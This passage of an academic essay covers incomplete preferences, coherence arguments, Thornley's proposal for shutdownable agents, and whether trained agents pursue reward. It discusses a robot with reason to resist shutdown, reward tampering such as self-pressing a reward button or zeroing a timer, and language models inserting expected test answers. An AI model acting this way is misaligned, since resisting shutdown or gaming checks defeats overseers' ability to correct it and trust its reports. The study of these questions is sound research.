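This differs from liking the two routes equally. If the robot were indifferent, any improvement to the slow route would make the robot prefer it. But if the slow route's chance of delivering on time rises from 0.60 to 0.61, all the functions rank it above the old slow route, yet only some rank it above the fast route. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. People seem to have such gaps too. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose if a dollar were added to the egg.

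The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. She thinks such options can still be compared. If she is right, an agent may have excellent reasons for each of two goals and still have no exact rate at which it ought to trade one for the other. A realist can accept this, as Parfit did when he said that truths about relative worth are often imprecise. A Humean can accept it too, and say that an agent's concerns sometimes don't determine an exact rate.

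Defenders of completeness don't have to assume that anyone has ranked every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson compares an agent to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but can work each one out when asked. So a person has a gap in her preferences if she thinks about the egg and the album and still can't rank them, but not if she has simply never thought about them.

Forcing someone to choose between two options can make a sensible person look irrational. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two replies is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who can't compare them may choose at random, and choose differently the next time. A system that learns from these answers will model the inconsistency as error.

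### Can gaps cost an agent anything?

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will pursue plans that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't mention such plans. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of these fails for agents with gaps in their preferences.

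Suppose the robot is about to take the slow route, which has a 0.60 chance of an on-time delivery. Someone offers to swap this for the fast route, and then to swap the fast route for a worse version of the slow one, with a 0.55 chance. The robot has no preference at either step, so it might accept both swaps. It would then make, on average, five fewer on-time deliveries per hundred trips and get nothing in return.

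Thornley's solution is that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. A robot that has swapped the slow route for the fast one must then refuse the second swap. It loses nothing by refusing, because it didn't prefer the worse slow route to the fast one.

He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It prefers B, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. C is worse than B, so it is also worse than A. Everything the agent could get by turning down A was worse than A, so an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned A down.

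Gustafsson had already objected to a similar rule. Once the robot has given up the original slow route, that route is gone, and he asks why it should affect what the robot does next. He also describes a longer series of offers that makes the loss certain for a cautious agent without such a rule:

1. The robot can accept the slow route at 0.55 instead of 0.60.
2. If it refuses, it can accept the slow route at 0.50.
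3. If it refuses again, it can accept the fast route.
4. If it refuses that too, it must choose between the original slow route and a slightly worse fast one.

The robot reasons backwards. It might choose the worse fast route at the end, so it would take the fast route at the third step to avoid that risk. At the second step it would then be choosing between the fast route and the slow route at 0.50, and might pick either. To avoid ending up with 0.50, it accepts 0.55 immediately. With Thornley's rule, it could refuse all three offers and keep its original route.

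Gustafsson's objection shows at most that breaking the rule isn't irrational, which doesn't make it irrational to keep the rule. An agent that keeps it avoids these losses without ever acting against its preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that engineers needn't care whether sticking to a plan is irrational, as long as they can train a system to do it. Even if gaps were irrational, the robot could close this one by settling on a *w* of 100 or 1,000, and either would protect it equally well.

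Other critics doubt that agents would keep the gaps in their preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine two friends, John and David, choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. If each can veto any swap, they may get stuck with mushroom even though they could have reached pepperoni by switching to anchovy first. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the friends would do better by committing in advance to accept certain swaps with certain probabilities, and that such commitments complete their joint preferences.

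In the comments on the post, Thornley replied that friends who see both swaps coming can make them. Wentworth answered that people rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley then suggested treating anchovy as a gamble that includes some chance of pepperoni later. Petersen (2023) supports him in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proving that agents following a related rule can avoid foreseeable losses under uncertainty.

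One commenter worried that an agent following Thornley's rule would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, because each choice restricts later ones. Petersen argues that this confuses what an agent does with what it was free to do. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. He also proves that agents that meet options they hadn't thought of will keep some gaps, however many choices they make.

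Two objections are harder to answer. Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap in its preferences may have no reason to preserve it, since however the agent filled the gap, it wouldn't do anything it now disprefers. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with gaps can't always keep their preferences transitive if they also follow the plausible principle of not dispreferring an option that never does worse than the alternative. If he is right, such agents must give up either that principle or the transitivity that Thornley's proof relies on.

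Thornley defends gaps because he wants AI systems that don't resist being switched off. The robot that valued its survival at 60 deliveries had a reason to escape the scrapyard. He proposes training agents to prefer one future to another only when both are the same length, so no number of extra deliveries would make them prefer a longer future to a shorter one. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way, and they did nearly as well as possible on the measures the researchers chose.

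Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these measures hide a drawback. In one small game, an agent has two moves unless it presses a button that gives it three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but an agent trained as Thornley proposes presses it only about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra moves would bring. This is a serious objection to the design, but it shows that such agents can be less useful, not that their preferences are incoherent.

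### Goals on different scales

An engineer who didn't know what value to give *w* might try to treat both goals equally. She could add each route's time in minutes to its number of near misses with pedestrians, and choose the route with the lower total.

| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 10 | 40 |
| Near misses | 4 | 1 |
| Total, with time in minutes | 14 | 41 |
| Total, with time in hours | 4.17 | 1.67 |

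The fast route wins if she measures time in minutes, but the slow route wins if she uses hours. She could prevent the reversal by multiplying the weight on time by 60 when she switches to hours, but then the weights are no longer equal. "Equal weight" has no meaning until someone says how many near misses a minute is worth, which is the same kind of question as how many late parcels an injury is worth.

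She could instead rescale each goal so that the best available route scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The two routes then tie. Now add a third route that takes 130 minutes and has four near misses. It is worse than both the others, but it stretches the scale for time, so the slow route's score for time rises from 0 to 0.75 and the slow route wins. If the third route had taken 40 minutes and had 31 near misses, the fast route would have won. So the ranking of the first two routes depends on a third that nobody would take.

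Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply the missing unit. If we apply it to each goal separately, its uniqueness clause lets us stretch one goal's scale without stretching the other's. Applying it to the robot's preferences as a whole gives an exact trade-off between the goals, but only because those preferences already contained one.

### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

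Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some decisions no satisfactory trade-off may exist. He is concerned with AI systems that affect who lives and how well, such as those that allocate medical care. Suppose such a system is meant to promote both the total and the average wellbeing of a population, and weights them so that they count equally for 8 billion people. For 800 billion people, the total would count a hundred times as much, and the average would hardly matter.

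His main evidence comes from impossibility theorems proved by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of these can be illustrated with made-up welfare scores:

1. Start with a million people at a welfare of 100. Raise them all to 101 and add 999 million people whose lives are just worth living, at 1. Since nobody is worse off and every added life is worth living, the result seems no worse.
2. Now give all one billion people a welfare of 2. This is far more equal, and the total is higher, so it also seems no worse.
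3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

It follows that a population of a billion people at welfare level 3 is better than one of a million at level 100. But many people believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large. If the million at 100 is such a population, these judgments form a cycle, and no utility function can be consistent with all of them. Choosing other numbers doesn't remove the conflict, because Arrhenius's theorem covers the general case.

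Eckersley adds that learning values from people wouldn't solve the problem if the system still ended up with a single complete ranking. He would rather leave some comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because transitivity would settle a single open one from the other three. Another option is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1. At least one judgment therefore has a probability of a quarter or more of being violated.

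These theorems show that consistency can give people a strong reason to change what they want, because they may be unable to keep all of their firm convictions, but the theorems don't show which one to give up. Some philosophers accept that the enormous population is better. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much. Declining to build one in is reasonable even if one of the answers is correct.

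He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals wouldn't try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of goals. This is doubtful, because money and computing power would help a robot whether its *w* should be 100 or 10,000, so uncertainty about *w* wouldn't remove its reason to acquire them.

### Convergence or lasting disagreement

Experiments on reflection could provide evidence that we can't get from consistency alone. An experiment might start with a thousand robots whose values of *w* range from 0.1 to ten million, along with a few that want people to get hurt. They all learn the same facts, remove any inconsistencies and listen to one another's arguments. If nearly all of them ended up between 5,000 and 20,000, that would favour the realists, and Humeans would have to find some shared concern that explained the agreement. If they settled into separate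 groups, each consistent and unmoved by anything the others could tell it, that would favour Street and Joyce, who think that where reflection leads depends on where it begins. Or the robots might agree that *w* should be at least 1,000 but never agree on anything more exact, as we would expect if Parfit is right about imprecision.

None of these results would be conclusive. A realist could explain disagreement by saying that some groups were blind to certain reasons, though this would be less convincing if those groups reasoned well about everything else. Agreement would be weak evidence if the robots had similar origins, as would agreement between the measured preferences of language models that learned from much the same human writing. The robots would also need to reflect in different ways, since agents that all valued simplicity might agree on a simple answer for that reason alone.

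## The view that every goal is a goal of maximising reward

An agent that obeys the four axioms chooses as though it were maximising a utility function, but that function scores whole outcomes. If the delivery robot received one score at the end of each year, it would struggle to work out which of its thousands of turns and stops were mistakes. Reinforcement learning therefore scores each step and adds up the scores. In his reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, Richard Sutton claims that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a stream of single numbers. If he is right, we lose nothing by describing the robot's concerns for parcels and bystanders as parts of a single concern for reward.

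### From goals to intelligence

Sutton had said that rewards can represent all goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that pursuing a single reward can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. For example, a squirrel that only wants to be full has to tell good nuts from bad ones, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places.

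"Reward Is Enough" argues that almost any reward could produce intelligence, because the natural world is so demanding. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To maximise its reward, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, learn to quarry and shape stone, and start a pebble company. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, though nobody rewarded it specifically for either. This is only a limited test, because Go is much simpler than a squirrel's world.

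Silver and colleagues also argue that imitation isn't enough. A huge record of squirrels gathering nuts won't show an agent how to build a nut harvester. In 2025, Silver and Sutton developed this into a case for "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A human judge who scores a plan in advance can't reward it for being better than the judge realises. This is a good argument about how to make systems more capable, but somebody still has to decide how much a lower heart rate is worth against an evening's enjoyment. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, so the users would still be setting the priorities.

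The pebble collector is in effect another of Bostrom's sand-counters. If a reward for pebbles could produce as much intelligence as a reward for human welfare, the fact that a reward produces intelligence is no evidence that it is worth pursuing. Reward could also be enough to produce intelligence without being necessary for it, so some intelligent agents could still have values that did not depend on reward.

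### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals fit Sutton's hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles on histories. A history is a sequence of steps, and at each step the agent observes something and then acts.

If the preferences obey the four axioms, a reward for them always exists. We can pay the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings about. If *h* is the history so far and *t* the new step, the reward is

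$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

and these payments add up to the utility of the whole history, taking the empty history as zero. The drawback is that each payment may depend on everything that has happened before. Standard reinforcement learning uses a reward that depends only on the latest step, and for this the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference.

Write *t·A* for the gamble *A* with the step *t* added at the start. The axiom requires a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 for each step, such that for all gambles *A* and *B*

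$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

This means that putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(*t*), whatever the futures are. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward *r* for single steps such that

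$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

For the main step of the proof, let *A* be any history *h* and let *B* be the empty history, whose utility is zero. The axiom then gives *u*(*t·h*) = *u*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), and we can call *u*(*t*) the reward for *t*.

Their example is an agent for which γ is 1 at every step. Suppose this agent is a robot, and a fair coin decides whether it has a good day worth 10 or a poor day worth 3. Before one of the two, it has to wait for a lift, which has a reward of −2. If the wait comes only before the good day, the gamble is worth ½(−2 + 10) + ½(3) = 5.5. If it comes only before the poor day, the gamble is worth ½(10) + ½(−2 + 3), which is also 5.5. The robot is therefore indifferent between the two gambles.

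With a γ of 0.9, the good day after a wait is worth −2 + 9 = 7, and the poor day after a wait is worth 0.7. The two gambles are now worth 5 and 5.35, so the robot prefers to delay the poor day. It becomes indifferent if the delayed day in each gamble has a chance of 10 in 19 instead of one half, as the axiom requires. So the axiom allows impatience, but it doesn't allow an earlier step to reverse which of two futures is better.

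### Keeping to the same side

Some ordinary goals break this rule. In 2021, David Abel and several co-authors found examples that no reward for the latest step can express, and Bowling and colleagues traced one kind to the fifth axiom. That kind requires an agent to act differently in two situations, but requiring it to act the same way in both causes the same problem.

Suppose the delivery robot goes down a hospital corridor every morning and comes back every evening, whether it keeps to the left or the right. The staff don't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same one both times, so that they know where to expect it. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. A reward expresses this goal if both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

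Write *e*(L) and *e*(R) for the evening rewards. Left-left and left-right earn the same in the morning, so left-left can earn more only if

$$e(L) > e(R)$$

Right-right and right-left also earn the same in the morning, so right-right can earn more only if

$$e(R) > e(L)$$

No pair of numbers satisfies both inequalities. Changing the morning rewards doesn't help, because they cancel out of each comparison.

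A reward that can depend on what the robot did in the morning solves the problem. The robot gets 1 in the evening if it uses the same side as it did in the morning, and 0 otherwise. The robot, or whoever gives the reward, then has to remember only which side it used. Rewards that depend on longer histories can require far more information. For 30 trips with a choice of two sides, a reward that depends only on the latest step needs 60 numbers, while one that depends on the whole history could need a separate number for each of more than a billion possible histories. Bowling and colleagues note that a reward depending on the whole history may be impossible for any limited agent or observer to compute. It would also be hard to learn from, since an agent never meets the same complete history twice.

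Designers can usually add the relevant fact to the description of the robot's situation, so that "evening, after using the left side" and "evening, after using the right side" become different situations, but they have to know in advance which facts will matter.

Another of the 2021 examples concerns what an agent would do in situations it never meets. Suppose two robots behave identically, except that at a level crossing one would stop and the other would drive through. An owner may prefer the one that would stop, even if the town has no level crossings. Both robots then have the same experiences, so even a reward that depends on the whole history would be the same for both. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. That assumption is sensible for most engineering tasks, but people do care about such differences. For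 example, someone may want a friend who would stand by her in a crisis, even if she doesn't expect one.

### Safety limits and incomparable goods

Engineers often set priorities by imposing a limit, such as asking for as many deliveries as possible while the average risk stays below some level. Such a limit can conflict with independence, one of the original four axioms. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, the robot delivers one extra parcel on a fast day, with a safety score of −1, and no extra parcel on a careful day, with a safety score of 1. The average safety score must not fall below 0.

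A coin toss between a fast day and a careful day meets the limit, while a certain fast day doesn't, so the toss is better. Now suppose that the robot picks one of these two options and then a second coin is flipped. On heads it gets a careful day, and on tails it gets the option it picked. If it picked the toss, it gets a quarter of an extra parcel on average. If it picked the certain fast day, it gets half an extra parcel on average, and its average safety score is exactly 0, which meets the limit. The fast day is now the better pick, although under independence, adding the same chance of a careful day to both options shouldn't change their order.

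One can reply that the goal itself is at fault. When the second coin lands on tails, this robot goes ahead with a fast day that it would have refused if there had been no coin. It does so because of a careful day that never happened. Bowling and colleagues think that letting unreal pasts affect one's choices is much harder to defend than rejecting independence in the abstract. They have a point about a single robot. But an engineer with a thousand robots may want the limit to apply to the whole fleet, and then other robots do have the careful days.

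Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are more worried about completeness. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure, yet anyone who writes a reward function has to give both a number on the same scale. They want researchers to notice what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals. They don't reject Sutton's hypothesis, and even admit that it hardly deserves to be called a dogma.

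So the expressibility claim is false if it covers every possible set of values, because it fails for a robot with gaps in its preferences. It is true for agents that obey the four axioms, as long as the reward can depend on enough of the past.

### How little it takes to express a goal as reward

Where the hypothesis is true, we may learn little from it. If the robot gets a reward of zero whatever it does, every policy earns the maximum, so the robot maximises reward however it behaves. Abel's test rules this out because it requires bad policies to earn less than good ones, but a reward for following a fixed list of instructions passes. A stone also earns the maximum if it gets a reward of 1 for every second it stays where it is. Silver and colleagues accept that one can choose a reward to fit any behaviour, so they intend their own hypothesis to be more informative.

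Conversely, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose we watch the robot take the slow route every day instead of crossing the busy square. Its *w* could be 390, 10,000 or a million. It might instead earn reward for avoiding crowds, driving long distances or obeying a list of instructions. We could test some of these by emptying the square or closing the slow route, but a finite number of tests would still leave many candidates. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues fixes the reward up to a choice of scale, but only if we know how the agent ranks every gamble on every history, including histories it will never face.

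Even rewards mean little until we know how to combine them. Abel and Ho ask what the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 means. Its total is 5, which is more than the total of 3 for the sequence 3, 0, 0, 0. But if each step counts half as much as the one before, the first sequence is worth 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2, and the second is still worth 3.

Describing an agent's goal as reward also does not show how the agent works, since the description fits a robot that only follows its programmers' list. Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that any system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". But a system can do that without receiving, calculating or wanting a reward. Even a system that did learn from reward may not pursue it, as the AI researcher Alex Turner argues.

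### Desire as a state of the reward system

Timothy Schroeder, by contrast, asks what mechanism in the brain causes the action, pleasure and attention that people associate with desire. He thinks the evidence points to the reward system, which releases dopamine. In his view, this system produces an unconscious kind of learning, so he concludes that to desire something is for thoughts or perceptions of it to drive this learning. People can learn the word "desire" without knowing this, just as they can learn the word "water" without knowing its chemistry. *In Praise of Desire*, by Arpaly and Schroeder, accordingly treats desires as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to.

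The reward theory handles some cases better than the usual theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He doesn't seem to *want* the radios on, and on the reward theory he doesn't, provided that a radio's coming on has no effect on his learning. Addiction also supports the theory, since people can badly want a drug that brings them no pleasure and that they don't expect to enjoy, according to *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

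The theory also suggests what an agent's priorities might consist in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent's readiness to help her child varies with her mood and sleepiness, even though she cares about the child just as much. If a desire's strength is the amount of learning that satisfying it would cause, that strength can stay constant while the desire's effects on behaviour vary. We could then, in principle, measure how much she cares about her child compared with her career, though this wouldn't show whether her priorities are the right ones.

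The oddest consequence is that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, as long as it could represent the weather and learn in the right way. Schroeder can reply that science often overturns our ideas about what is essential to a thing. This reply works only if the reward system is a single mechanism that does one job. Leonard Katz doubts this in his review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Dopamine signals carry information about novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and some dopamine neurons respond to pain. If there is no single mechanism, it may be better to say that someone desires a thing when she shows enough of the usual signs, none of which is essential.

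Katz also suspects that the argument uses "reward" in two senses. Psychologists use the word for anything that strengthens the behaviour that led to it, whether or not the animal notices. In everyday life a reward is something people deserve or knowingly work for. Being rewarded in the everyday sense plausibly means getting something one wants, and learning theory may well explain reward in the psychologists' sense. But we can combine these two claims to explain what wanting is only if the two senses are the same. Schroeder could drop this argument and rely on the evidence about the brain, though Katz thinks he overstates that evidence.

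Katz also objects to Schroeder's account of final goals. Schroeder thinks that basic desires are stable. Hunger comes and goes, so he treats a desire for food as a means to keeping blood sugar and other quantities at their normal levels. Katz finds it hard to believe that normal levels are all that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for their own sake. This objection seems right. A bodily system may have the function of regulating blood sugar even if the child doesn't have that goal, just as a father's reward system can respond to his daughter's success without being what he cares about.

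### Expecting a reward and receiving one

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. In one of his cases, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and then he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he didn't want the bar, because it didn't turn out to be rewarding. In another case, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. Their theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs even before she tried them.

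It is simpler to say that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner, though it is possible, as a defender can say, that she had always wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober proposes that to desire something is for one's reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. His better argument is that Homer's desire has to make him unwrap the bar before he has received anything from it, and only the expectation exists early enough to do that.

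Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option, arguing that desires, unlike expectations, can't be true or false. Hume would have agreed, since he thought passions don't represent anything. Pober answers that desires already involve representations of what we want, so there is no obvious reason why they shouldn't also represent it as rewarding. If he is right, Homer's desire for the chocolate was in a sense mistaken, and desires are closer to Sutton and Barto's values, which predict reward, than to rewards.

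The difference matters for blame. As Pober interprets the research, an addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder can therefore say that addiction distorts a prediction without changing the addict's real desires, which makes him less responsible for taking the drug. On Pober's theory, the distorted prediction is itself a desire, so the addict doesn't have this excuse.

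Both versions could apply to machines. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan concludes that a common kind of learning program, in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them, could have desires, since Schroeder's theory requires neither consciousness nor a body. But engineers often switch off learning before they put a system to work. If they did this to a delivery robot that had learned to avoid people, Schroeder's theory would imply that it no longer wanted to avoid them, although it drove exactly as before. A defender could compare the robot to the man with the radios. But it would still find new ways around people when a street was closed, and would still deliver late to keep them safe, so it is hard to say what it would lack apart from the learning itself.

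### Minds that evaluate

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) makes the more cautious claim that the mind, besides working out how things are, constantly and automatically marks them as better or worse, and uses these marks to select what to look at, remember and do. One piece of evidence comes from experiments that show a different picture to each eye. People see the two pictures alternately, but they tend to see a picture associated with a reward more, and one associated with a punishment less. People are also more likely to remember to do something later if they will be paid for it. Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, tends to impair this kind of memory.

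This is evidence that evaluation affects much of what the mind does, including things that seem to have little to do with desire. Haas considers two stronger claims, that evaluation guides all selection in the mind and that thinking depends on evaluation, but makes neither. A long list of examples can't establish a claim about everything, and Haas expects evolution to have left some abilities that don't rely on evaluation in any interesting way.

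On Haas's account, what counts as rewarding depends on the agent's goals. Coffee, for example, is valuable to someone who wants a productive morning but not to someone who wants to sleep. If so, at least some goals have to be in place before the rewards that depend on them, which makes it harder to defend the claim that valuing something is just having it drive one's reward system. Haas doesn't make that claim, but someone who does could reply that those goals rest on earlier rewards, such as food and warmth, which evolution built in. Haas leaves open how the mind assigns rewards, but discusses a proposal by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that some rewards measure how close people are to goals they have set themselves, like going to graduate school. On that proposal, a good exam result is rewarding to a student because she already wants to get in. The reward can help her learn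 how to study, but it doesn't explain why she wants to go.

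## The view that reward teaches or informs but is not what is valued

Several writers think reward usually shapes what an agent does without being what it wants, as with the student who wants to go to graduate school. Some hold that reward only trains an agent, which need not want the reward or even know that it exists. Others treat reward as evidence that an agent uses to learn what matters. On either account, the training claim can be true of an agent while the motive claim is false, as with the delivery robot that leaves its points switch alone.

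### What reward does to a network

Temporal-difference learning corrects an agent's predictions. Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train many AI systems, change the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE. For a single decision, it changes the parameters θ as follows:

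$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network picks action *a* in situation *s*. The term beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. *G* is the total reward that followed, and α controls the size of the change. A large reward gives a large push towards repeating the action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a negative total pushes the opposite way.

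Suppose a delivery robot's network has one parameter, θ, and makes one decision, whether to take the slow route. The probability of the slow route is 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), which is one half at the starting value of θ = 0. The gradient is 1 minus this probability if the robot took the slow route, and minus the probability if it took the fast one. The learning rate α is 0.2. On Monday the robot takes the slow route, arrives on time and receives a reward of 1, so θ rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of the slow route rises to 52.5 per cent. On Tuesday it takes the fast route, knocks someone over and receives a reward of −10, so θ rises by 0.2 × (−10) × (−0.525) = 1.05, and the probability of the slow route rises to 76 per cent.

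The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The network receives a description of the situation and produces a probability. It has no input for the reward, and its single parameter couldn't represent a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the procedure to learning from labelled examples, where the labels are the agent's own past actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

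Programmers often subtract a baseline, such as the robot's usual reward, before multiplying. With a baseline of 2, Monday's reward of 1 would have made the slow route less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage or discourage an action, depending on the baseline. Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the training, because the changes it adds cancel out on average: if *p* is the probability of the slow route, *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)(−*p*) = 0.

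A larger network could still represent reward and pursue it. If thoughts about reward led to well-rewarded actions, the update would strengthen those thoughts like anything else that did. The formula shows only that an agent can learn from reward without having such thoughts.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner draws a stronger conclusion in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He judges what an agent values by what it reliably chooses when it can either get reward without completing its task or complete the task without reward. He also denies that a reward function is a kind of utility function, because a utility measures how good an outcome is, whereas a reward changes a network. For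 example, a designer might reward a robot for each step towards a door without caring about the steps themselves.

Turner's main example is a robot that learns to tidy up because someone presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would only train it to press the button again, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. So a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone. This is the goal-preservation argument, and Turner thinks it also explains why most people avoid becoming addicts. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, before it could foresee the effects, it might well get hooked. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until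 the robot can foresee them.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that they need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, it will do as well by chasing red things as by wanting reward. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their goal.

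Textbooks contain proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an agent would learn to value the task instead of the reward. He argued that where the two differ even slightly, an agent that asks which action will earn reward gets more of it than one that tries to do the job, and training favours whatever gets more. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might first learn to like the task, then understand its situation and avoid experiences that would change what it likes. That seems plausible if reward and task differ only in rare cases, such as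 breaking into the computer that stores the points, but less plausible if they differ a little in every episode, as when a person scores the work and a bit of flattery nearly always helps.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the world to predict what will happen. This excludes AIXI, which maximises reward by design, and arguably people, who often imagine the results of an action before choosing it.

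### A planner inside the network

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks the claim fails even within that limit, because a model-free procedure can produce an agent that isn't model-free. In his example, REINFORCE trains a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to pull left, and if someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left indefinitely.

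A network with a memory can be given the record of its past rewards and trained in the same way on levers that sometimes swap. After training, its parameters are frozen, but when the levers swap it still changes over after pulling the wrong one a few times, perhaps five. Some invented figures show why it might wait for five failures. Suppose the good lever gives a reward on 80 per cent of pulls, the bad one gives a reward on 40 per cent, and the chance of a recent swap is 1 in 100. Each failure is three times as likely if the levers have swapped. After four failures in a row the odds of a swap are 81 to 99, and after five they are 243 to 99, so only then is a swap more likely than not. A network that behaves like this has learned to estimate which lever is more likely to give a reward and to act on that estimate.

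This is a good objection to any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce an agent that pursues reward, but it doesn't show how often training does produce one. Gwern says that depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computing power. The lever example also can't settle the matter by Turner's test, because getting a payout is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward.

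Other critics cite language models that cheat. Asked to write a program, a model sometimes inserts the answers that the tests check for, which earns full marks. Turner replies in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that people use "reward hacking" for two different things: meeting a task's literal requirements in a way nobody intended, and trying to increase reward for its own sake. Inserting the answers is clearly the first, and the model may simply have wanted the tests to pass. Even a model that writes about wanting a higher reward may be using the word loosely, copying the way people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

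Turner is right that cheating doesn't reveal a model's motive, but the line between his two categories, tampering with the reward and ordinary cheating, isn't sharp. One commenter mentions an AI that had to make a program run faster and instead altered the timer to show zero. That looks like tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and like ordinary cheating if the timer only supplies information to it, as a camera might. Another commenter describes models that want to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what earns marks than to what the user meant. Such a model could be reward-seeking in that it does what it believes the grader rewards, even against its users' wishes, without caring about any number in a computer's memory. For most practical purposes, that would be nearly as worrying as a model that did care about the number, but the difference matters for the claim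 about motive, because a model that wants to pass tests doesn't ultimately want reward.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that agents would form other goals first and learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. He now points out that language models read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He considers this outcome more likely than he once did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously, which only experiments on trained models can test.

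### Learning what one values

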